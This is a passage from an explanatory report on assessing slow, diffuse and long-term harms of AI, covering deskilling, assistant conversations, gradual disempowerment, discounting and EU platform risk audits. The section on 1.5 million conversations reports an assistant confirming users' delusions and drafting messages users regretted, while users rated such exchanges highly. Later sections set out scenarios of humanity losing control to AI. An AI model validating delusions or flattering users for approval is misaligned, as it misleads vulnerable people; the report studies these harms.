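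A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
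| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. If so, the Norwegian result is more reassuring for hospitals that drop the software than for those that keep it and occasionally have to work without it. That result is also uncertain. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. The study had no group that never used AI, so extra practice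 during the study could have masked a loss.

An ordinary trial before release would not have found this loss of skill, if it is real, because such trials measure how well doctors do while using the software. According to Zhou, a review of 44 randomised trials found that doctors did better with AI on this measure, with adenoma detection rates of 44.7 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent without it. To look for lost skill, a trial would have to run for months and then have the same doctors work without the software.

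### 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for signs that people were handing over their judgement to Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Losing a skill counts only if she needs it to form accurate beliefs, make authentic value judgements or act in line with her values, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

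Researchers had AI models rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, they mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. The researchers calculate that, at that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. In a few cases the harm had visibly happened, as when users sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

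The researchers also rated more than 500,000 conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common. Users raised personal subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. New models, more vulnerable users or a greater willingness to confide could each have contributed, and the researchers could not separate their effects. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, so a company that relied on approval ratings might count them as successes.

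This is good evidence of a diffuse harm and much weaker evidence of a cumulative one. Sharma and colleagues think that repeated episodes compound and could contribute to a gradual disempowerment of humanity. But they rated each conversation separately and did not track users across conversations, so they could not tell whether 50 bad conversations involved 50 people or one.

Before release, a tester could have checked whether Claude would confirm a delusion when prompted to, but it would have been much harder to estimate how often this happens in real use. At a rate of 0.076 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a nearly even chance of containing no severe cases, and the rising trend could only appear after release.

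### Better stories that are more alike

AI can improve a piece of writing while making it more like other people's. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a language model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study in which Padmakumar and He compared essays that people wrote alone, with a basic model, and with a model tuned using human feedback. Essays written with the tuned model were less diverse.

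*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) tested whether such effects last. In a seven-day experiment, 61 students produced 3,302 creative ideas, some with ChatGPT and some without. ChatGPT improved performance on the five days when students had it. When they worked without it on the seventh day, and again after 30 days, their performance returned to its starting level, but their ideas remained more alike. Larger studies are needed to confirm that this similarity outlasts the improvement in performance.

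The amount of sameness researchers find depends on how they measure it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models made the style more uniform but left the core content unchanged. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that a common measure of similarity responds first to text length. Some of the reported convergence may therefore be in length or phrasing more than in ideas.

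A rater who scored the stories one at a time would report only an improvement, because similarity is visible only when stories are compared. Yet this similarity is the easiest of the three effects to find before release. A developer could give 100 people the same task, have half of them use the model, and compare the results within days. A second session a month later would be enough to show whether the similarity persists.

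### From social harms to collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the idea of accumulation to *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. People who discuss this risk from AI usually assume a *decisive* route, in which a superintelligent system causes one sudden catastrophe. Kasirzadeh describes an *accumulative* route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken the economy, politics and public trust until some trigger causes an irreversible global collapse.

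Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens closely. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. A more stable world might repair its power grids and recover, but in this one already fragile markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

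Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little support to the idea that the damage would be permanent.

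The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions, which would make the idea useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it is realistic. She proposes that oversight bodies in different sectors share data and watch for critical thresholds, much as financial regulators do. But she doesn't say where the thresholds are, so a regulator can't tell how close society is to one. Her argument gives regulators a reason to study how social harms interact, but it doesn't provide a probability they could use in an assessment.

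### A duty to count other people's projects

US environmental law used to require federal agencies to add up small effects. Under 1978 regulations implementing the National Environmental Policy Act, agencies had to consider a project's impact together with that of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, no matter who carried them out. Before approving a road through a wetland, an agency had to consider the roads already there.

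The duty had limited force, because the Act requires agencies to consider environmental effects but not to choose the least harmful option. It was also part of a process that many people blamed for delays. In May 2025, in a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court complained that agencies were taking "ever more time" to prepare ever longer reports, and told lower courts to defer to agencies' reasonable conclusions. It also held that the agency in that case did not have to assess the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage.

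The first Trump administration dropped the explicit duty to consider cumulative effects from the National Environmental Policy Act regulations in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that had issued the regulations, revoked all of them, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made this final. The Council acted mainly because it concluded that it no longer had the power to bind other agencies after the president revoked the 1977 order on which the regulations rested.

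Agencies still had to follow their own rules, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* notes, but many have since rewritten them. In February 2026 the Department of the Interior rescinded more than 80 per cent of its rules under the Act, including the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

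The retreat shows that such a duty is politically fragile, but adding up effects may still be useful. For AI, the complaints about delay suggest that providers of accounting software should not each have to study the other 99 systems when a monitoring agency like the one Smuha proposes could keep the running total.

### What would settle the dispute

Defenders of risk assessment can say that accumulated harms require no new method, because assessors can group uses of AI by activity and add up their effects. Critics can reply that feedback and thresholds make any such sum too low. Long-running studies with comparison groups could show who is right. For example, a health service could introduce colonoscopy software at 40 hospitals in random order over two years, and have every doctor perform one examination in ten without it to test their unaided skill. If doctors lost no more skill than short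 trials would predict, adding up the effects would be good enough. If the loss kept growing, or remained after the software was removed, short assessments would be understating the harm. If doctors lost no skill at all, critics could no longer use this case, which is one of their best examples.

Detecting small effects requires large studies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, researchers need about 820 examinations in each group. To detect a one-point fall, they need about 31,500, and more if they allow for differences between doctors. A harm made up of many one-point losses is therefore much harder to establish than one large loss of the same total size.

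For assistants, Li and colleagues suggest varying one feature, such as memory or how readily the assistant agrees, and following users beyond a single session. That would show whether the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues affect users later. It would also require researchers to keep very personal histories, so Li and colleagues want consent, strict limits on data collection, and short retention periods.

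Firms and regions adopt AI at different times, so researchers could compare how many trainees qualify in each place five years later, even though nobody can assign a whole trade to work without AI. They would need to start while some offices still do the junior work by hand.

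## Harms that take years or decades

A study of trainees that began today would produce results in about 2031. By then most accounting firms may have bought the software, and those that had stopped training juniors might have nobody left to teach them. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, known as *Collingridge's dilemma*, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, businesses, laws and habits have adapted to it, and change is slow and expensive.

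In the ranking tool's first year, an employer who disliked the results could go back to reading applications. Ten years later, the recruiters who knew how to do that have left, and applicants write their CVs to score well with the software. The hiring records the company could use to train a better model mostly reflect the old model's choices. Historical accidents can also entrench a technology. US railways used more than twenty incompatible track widths before the Civil War. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), the Union's victory did much to decide which one became the standard.

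Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still correct later. An employer could follow this advice by filling one vacancy in ten without its AI hiring tool. This would take up recruiters' time, but it would keep them in practice and give the employer something to compare the tool with.

### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people can estimate probabilities, from *uncertainty*, where they cannot. Insurers know roughly how many houses burn down each year, but nobody has similar records for labour markets where software has ranked job applicants for twenty years. The AI Act's definition of risk includes the probability of harm but doesn't address cases where nobody can estimate it.

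In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2024) argues that the EU and the US have mistakenly applied risk management to generative AI. Risk management developed around software that engineers could specify precisely. Generative AI produces endlessly varied output and operates among people whose reactions are just as hard to predict, so an assessor cannot list the possible outcomes in advance, let alone estimate their probabilities.

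The distinction is less sharp in practice, since a Bayesian can assign a probability to any outcome. Still, a different prior would hardly change an estimate of next year's house fires, but it could easily double or halve an estimate of how many senior managers will be carers in 2040.

### What a loss in 2076 counts for today

Even a certain loss shrinks in a cost-benefit analysis if it is far enough away. Economists *discount* it with the formula

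present value = L ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

where L is the loss, r the yearly discount rate and t the number of years. The table shows what a loss of one billion counts for today, in millions.

| Years until the loss | 2% a year | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 820 | 744 | 508 |
| 50 | 372 | 228 | 34 |
| 100 | 138 | 52 | 1 |

The 3 and 7 per cent discount rates come from the 2003 version of US Circular A-4, and the 2 per cent rate comes from the withdrawn 2023 version. If preventing the loss in 50 years would cost 100 million now, an agency should pay if it uses the 3 per cent rate but not if it uses the 7 per cent rate.

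Discounting future money is reasonable, partly because people will probably be richer and a given sum will matter less to them. Money can also be invested now to compensate future victims. At 3 per cent a year, 228 million grows to a billion in 50 years. But this works only if someone sets up the fund and money can compensate the victims. Discounting lives the same way gives strange results. At 3 per cent, a billion deaths in 500 years count for fewer than 400 today.

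Irreversible losses strain both reasons. A carer who receives a payment in 2050 does not get back the career she missed, and no fund can buy back a trade's lost ability to train people. The assumption of growth may fail as well. Economists often build the discount rate from

r = δ + ηg

where δ is a preference for having things sooner, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With δ at 1 per cent, η at 1.5 and growth at 2 per cent, the rate is 4 per cent. If the harm is so large that consumption shrinks by 1 per cent a year instead, the rate is −0.5 per cent, and a billion lost in 50 years counts for about 1.28 billion today.

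One alternative is a discount rate that falls over time. If 3 and 7 per cent are equally plausible, the average of the two present values after 50 years is 131 million, equivalent to using a single rate of about 4.1 per cent. After 200 years the equivalent rate is about 3.4 per cent, because the present value at 7 per cent is by then so small that it adds almost nothing to the average.

Another approach is to assign a value to keeping a choice open. Suppose a profession could automate all its junior work now, with a 90 per cent chance of gaining 150 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 million because it could never train people again. The expected gain is 0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 35 million. Waiting five years would reduce the possible gain to 100 million. But if a trial during those years revealed whether the danger was real, the profession would automate only if it was safe,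 and the expected gain would be 0.9 × 100 = 90 million. Waiting is therefore worth more, provided that somebody runs the trial and competitors wait too.

Regulators can also refuse to trade off some losses at all, as under the severity-first rule. They then have to specify which losses those are, and they can't work that out from a discount rate.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Where there are no records to count, researchers often ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of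 severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two futures, one in which governments and companies carry on as now and one with "pragmatic" safeguards. They rated only risks they claimed expertise in, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. These five risks had the highest average severity.

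| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Two of the five are social processes that no single actor causes. Competitive dynamics means that developers or states race to stay ahead and release unsafe systems as a result, and power centralisation means that the owners of powerful AI accumulate wealth and influence. Experts thought safeguards would be much more effective against the race than against the concentration of power. One explained that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

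The five-year horizon leaves out most of the harms this section covers. Saeri and colleagues chose it because experts could still draw on visible trends, and they thought that 10 or 15 years would add much more uncertainty without making the answers clearly more useful. That is reasonable for setting next year's priorities, but an expert who was sure that hiring software would keep carers out of senior posts in 2040 could record only the harm expected by 2030. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on it, ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity but eighth when the researchers asked all participants to name their three greatest concerns. The researchers acknowledge that their severity scale may make sudden security disasters easier to picture than gradual social change.

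The percentages are weak evidence of how likely catastrophe is. An average of 18 per cent could mean that everyone said 18, or that a few people were nearly certain and most gave figures near zero. The experts disagreed most about the extremes. They were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and such specialists tend to give higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The estimates also depend on the threshold for catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, while forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

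The study is better evidence of what deserves a closer look. After reading one another's reasons, participants still put power centralisation near the top, and it was the second most common choice among their greatest concerns. The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth.

### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed account of long-term harm that no single failure causes also centers on competition and ordinary people's loss of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI systems never plot to seize power and each one does what its user asks. This could happen without the final catastrophe that Kasirzadeh's accumulative route requires.

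Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The more important reason, they think, is that all three need people. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them, and even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them.

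AI could remove this dependence. If it does most work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps human staff loses customers to one that does not, and a state that keeps human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. This can happen without anyone wanting the overall result. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and workers who are no longer needed gain nothing by striking. Incentives that already harm people, such as the profit in addictive entertainment, would remain, and AI would act on them more effectively.

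Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy government may not correct a failing economy, because businesses can also influence government. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both law and public opinion. An economic remedy can also create a political problem. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people have enough to live on but depend entirely on a state that no longer depends on them.

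In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, they can no longer secure land, energy or food against competing uses. Delegating decisions is harmless as long as people can take them back, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence.

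Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams work faster, the market will reward them even if their output reflects the users' own values less and less.

A product assessment would find nothing wrong at any stage, because every system works as intended. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking society-wide measures, such as labour's share of income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular culture that people create. If labour's share fell far below 60 per cent and stayed there, that would be early evidence for their argument.

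### Objections and replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, he argues, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and with truthful AI advisers they would see the danger coming and could agree to avoid it. He guesses that all humans losing power to AI that is technically under control is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

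Defenders of the argument answer that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. In a world without wages, shareholders who lost their shares couldn't rebuild their wealth by working, as workers who lose their savings can now. Defenders also doubt that formal authority guarantees real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. The comparison also supports the other side, though, because English kings lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution, which people noticed as they happened.

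Davidson's objection is not very reassuring for someone worried about ordinary people, because a carer in 2050 would lose control whether it passed to machines or to forty executives.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the harm. People do resist: English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. The EU, the US and China also have such different institutions that a uniform worldwide outcome seems unlikely. Omitting these checks is a serious gap in the argument, but how well resistance works depends on when it happens. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to make protest much harder later, and the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived.

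*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, gives the simpler answer that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are some evidence for this view, since they do little paid work and still have great influence in elections. But they live in states that need their children's work, so their influence does not show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

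The nearest historical test is the *rentier state*, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens and is often less accountable to them. The paper *Position* (2026) concludes that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after people. Norway complicates this reasoning because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. However, oil never replaced Norway's soldiers and civil servants, as AI might.

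In a later post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that readers accept the economic part of the argument but then avoid its implications for states and culture, or mistake it for a more familiar story. Readers may well do this, but that doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) argues that regulators should not wait for exact figures. For technologies that carry a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson, a law professor, recommends *maximin*, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If strict rules would leave society somewhere between 20 and 60 on a scale of welfare, and no rules would leave it between 0 and 100, maximin selects the strict rules, whatever the odds. Regulators still need a rough probability to judge whether a risk is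 nontrivial. Without that threshold, maximin would apply to almost any technology, because almost any could conceivably end in disaster. Tokson relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave a figure that high, depending on how the question was worded.

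The *precautionary principle* is a broader version of the same idea. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. Stricter versions require developers to prove that a product is safe. No company could prove what its hiring software will do to careers by 2040, so a strict version would ban the ranking tool. It might also ban colonoscopy software that finds growths doctors miss, and that delay could also lead to deaths.

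Kolt (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that companies underinvest in preventing diffuse harm to society because they do not pay for it, and that regulators tend to dismiss whatever is improbable or hard to quantify. He proposes that regulators make large-scale harm an explicit concern, use several unrelated methods in case one fails, choose methods that can be scaled up quickly, keep testing new ones, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. A *black swan* is a sudden, unexpected event, so the term fits a financial crash better than a slow change in who gets hired, but using several methods and testing them makes sense for slow harms too.

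Howell draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. If nobody can foresee the harms, she argues, rules written in advance will miss them and discourage useful products. She accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for particular uses, ways to put harm right, and insurance. This approach suits mistakes that people notice quickly and can reverse, and it produces the experience that, according to Collingridge's dilemma, is missing at the start. It is much less suitable for irreversible harm. Insurers also need some idea of the odds to set a premium. To seek redress, a carer would have to know in 2040 that she had missed a promotion because of software.

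A third group distrusts numerical estimates of far-future effects. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp criticise *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. If ten thousand trillion people might live in future, a one-in-a-million chance of saving them counts as much as saving ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive. Any present injustice then looks negligible. Müller and Spielkamp point out that these probabilities are opinions, not observed frequencies, and that the method favours disasters that are simple to model. They find it just as plausible that violations of rights could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a threat, but this longer chain of events gets less attention.

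The critics of arguments that rely on a probability or on trillions of future people do take long-term risks seriously. Their criticism barely applies to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument depends on neither. The critics' claim that such numbers divert resources is plausible but hard to prove. They cite $336 million that one foundation gave to AI safety research, but this supports their claim only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

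### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, finds that people who argue about jobs often hold different causal models: in one, AI takes over some tasks and leaves workers with better ones, and in the other it replaces the workers. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on the second model. Davidson and Howell both expect people to notice harm and correct it in time, while Tokson and Kolt fear that people will act too late. Records of how long earlier harms took to discover, and how much it cost to reverse them, would help settle this disagreement about timing.

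Other disagreements would remain even if forecasts were perfect. Tokson, unlike Howell, would give up a good deal of likely benefit to avoid the worst case. Müller and Spielkamp argue that no amount of future benefit can justify violating someone's rights today. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether peaceful disempowerment might be good, since few people regret that the aristocracy lost its influence through industrialisation. Someone who thinks human control matters for its own sake will reject this comparison, but someone who cares only about how well everyone lives may accept it.

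The choice of discount rate combines a factual question, how fast the economy will grow, with an ethical one, whether a person in 2076 should count for less because she lives later. If an agency published its results at 2, 3 and 7 per cent, readers could at least see how much its conclusion depends on the rate.

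## What happened when online platforms had to assess harm to society

Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the harm they may do to society. In late 2024 the first of them published their assessments, which allowed outsiders to check them. These assessments are the closest thing yet to a test of whether risk assessment can capture diffuse harm, because the Act names harms such as damage to public debate and mental health, and the companies have detailed records of what millions of people see.

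### What the companies have to do

The duty applies to services that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, about a tenth of the population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, X, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok, Temu and Zalando among the companies covered. The ranking tool is outside the Act's strictest rules because it is a product for employers. But LinkedIn recommends vacancies to millions of people, so it should consider whether its software steers carers towards lower-paid work.

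Under Article 34, a company identifies the *systemic risks* that come from the design of its service or from the way people use it. The Act sorts them into four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

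The company judges the severity and probability of each risk and considers how its recommender and advertising systems contribute. It does this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. Article 35 then requires it to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

Each year, the company pays an independent auditor to check its compliance. The company publishes the assessment and the audit but may remove confidential information. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study the risks. If the Commission finds a breach, it can order changes and impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It can also settle a case by accepting binding commitments from the company.

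In principle, this addresses several objections to the AI Act. The categories include the interests of society as a whole, an outsider checks the assessment, and the public can read it.

### Banks before 2008

The idea of systemic risk is familiar from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank had enough capital to absorb its own losses. But many banks owned similar mortgage securities and depended on similar short-term loans. One bank could sell its securities without affecting the price much, but when many sold at once, prices collapsed, and even banks that had looked safe made heavy losses. Governments then created bodies such as the European Systemic Risk Board to watch the financial system as a whole.

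The Digital Services Act still requires each company to assess only its own services. Suppose three video apps each decide that showing someone ten weight-loss videos a day is tolerable. A teenager who uses all three may see thirty, and no company's assessment covers the total. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, comes closest to supervising the whole system. Together with the Commission, it must report each year on the most prominent and recurrent risks across all the services.

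### What reviewers found in the reports

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* examines the first round of assessments and audits, published by 19 services. The institute welcomes the new transparency but finds that many companies concentrated on what users post and largely ignored the design of their products. Snapchat's owner wrote seven pages about well-being without considering whether disappearing messages, or a feature that recommends adults to minors, might contribute to harm. YouTube considered whether its design could cause behavioural addiction in children and mentioned screen-time limits as a remedy, but did not say whether they work. TikTok offers a similar tool, and documents from US lawsuits show that its staff expected such tools to have little effect.

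In *From First to Second Iteration*, two civil society groups, Civil Liberties Union for Europe and European Partnership for Democracy (2026), reviewed the second-round reports of seven services. They rated how well the companies dealt with risks to elections and public debate.

| Company | Design as a source of risk | Breadth of risks to public debate | Whether outsiders can check the remedies | Openness about staff and consultation |
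|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google (Search, YouTube) | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

The highest score any company received was "limited", the middle of a five-level scale. The companies mostly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign governments that spread disinformation, and treated their own ranking software as neutral. They also tended to treat public debate as something to protect during elections. X recognised more clearly than the others that people may stop speaking or see only one side of an argument.

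The two groups list the questions behind their ratings but give no rule for turning the answers into a level, so another reviewer might have rated LinkedIn differently. Their complaint about missing data is easier to check. They looked for data on the variety of civic content users see and on how much ranking software amplifies it, and found none.

*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, published in March 2026 by the civil society organisation ECNL, covers reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube between 2023 and 2025. Each report is over 100 pages, yet ECNL could not work out how the companies had reached their ratings. TikTok, for example, rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without rating any right separately. The reports also contain little information about how risks are distributed. X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's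 24 official languages, so an EU-wide average could hide much worse protection for people who write in those languages.

ECNL found that the substance of the platforms' later reports had not meaningfully improved. The reports were easier to read, though, and all except YouTube's now had a section on fundamental rights.

One of ECNL's criticisms is weaker than it looks. TikTok reported that its automated moderation was over 98 per cent accurate, but about 43 per cent of the more than three million complaints about its moderation in the first half of 2025 succeeded. Both figures could be true, because people are more likely to complain about a wrong decision. If TikTok's software removed 100 million items with a 2 per cent error rate, it would have wrongly removed two million, more than enough to explain 1.3 million successful complaints. ECNL is right, though, that TikTok should have discussed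 the two figures together.

All three reviews find that the platforms' assessments contain little about design, describe their methods vaguely and provide too little data. The reviews are not fully independent, since ECNL cites earlier work by the other reviewers, and both its brief and the two groups' review argue for stricter scrutiny. The reviewers also saw only the published versions, but the Commission, which can demand internal documents, has made similar criticisms.

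### Scales that cannot be compared

Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compares the scales that social media companies used to rate the severity of harms. Snapchat's has three levels, Pinterest's has four, and those of LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X have five. Google has no scale. The companies also define severity differently, so a "medium" rating doesn't mean the same thing across companies. Google and TikTok both consider how many people a harm affects. Google also considers whether the harm can be put right, while TikTok considers what kind of harm it is, who suffers it and whether it reaches beyond individuals to society.

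Before accounting for safeguards, Facebook put child sexual abuse material in tier 5, hate speech in tier 4 and intellectual property breaches in tier 2. After accounting for them, it put all three in tier 2. Facebook may have excellent defences against child sexual abuse material, but a reader would need evidence of how much they reduce the risk before accepting that it belongs in the same tier as intellectual property breaches.

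Watolla's main target is the European Board's first annual report. The Board listed risks and remedies but did not examine which risks were most common, how they differed between countries or which remedies worked. It also declined to identify best practices or to judge whether anyone had complied. This is rather as if a financial supervisor had responded to the 2008 crisis by summarising the banks' annual reports. (Watolla also accuses the Board of leaving out foreseeable risks, but the sentence quoted as evidence seems to mean the opposite, that the Board does not claim to list risks that have already materialised.)

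### The companies' and regulators' defence

X wrote in its 2024 assessment that it operates in a "multi-platform risk environment" and that many harms on its service begin offline. This is partly an excuse, but it is also true. A false story about an election may start at a rally, spread through private messages and reach X last, so X cannot measure the story's full effect. That is a reason to supervise the system as a whole more closely, but it doesn't excuse X from studying what its own ranking software adds to the harm.

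The regulators can say that the regime is young. The Board described its cautious approach as appropriate for now and expects a clearer picture as its annual reports accumulate. The Commission had issued no formal guidance on assessing systemic risks when the first reports appeared, so each company and auditor largely invented a method. *From First to Second Iteration* accepts that this variety was understandable at first, because a rigid template might have hidden problems that a freer format could reveal.

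The example of child safety supports this defence. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their practices with these guidelines. Snapchat added the risks of children under 13 using its app and of children being recruited into crime. Companies also paid more attention to generative AI, and Google added the risk that users form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports don't establish whether users are safer.

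Audits have had mixed results. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but it has no power to make Pornhub change.

### Fines, findings and promises

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Act, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. In 2026 it turned to the risk assessments themselves.

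| Service | Date in 2026 | What the Commission criticised | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | February | Addictive design, such as infinite scroll | Preliminary findings |
| Facebook and Instagram | First half | Poor assessment of use by children under 13 | Preliminary findings |
| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos | First half | Poor assessments and weak age checks | Preliminary findings |
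| Temu | May | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products | €200 million fine |
| TikTok | November | Repeated recommendation of harmful themes | Preliminary findings |
| Facebook and Instagram | December | Poor assessment and control of scam advertisements | Preliminary findings |

*What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, also mentions preliminary findings on addictive design at Facebook and Instagram. The Commission called Meta's assessment of under-13s "incomplete and arbitrary" because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence of how many young children use the two services.

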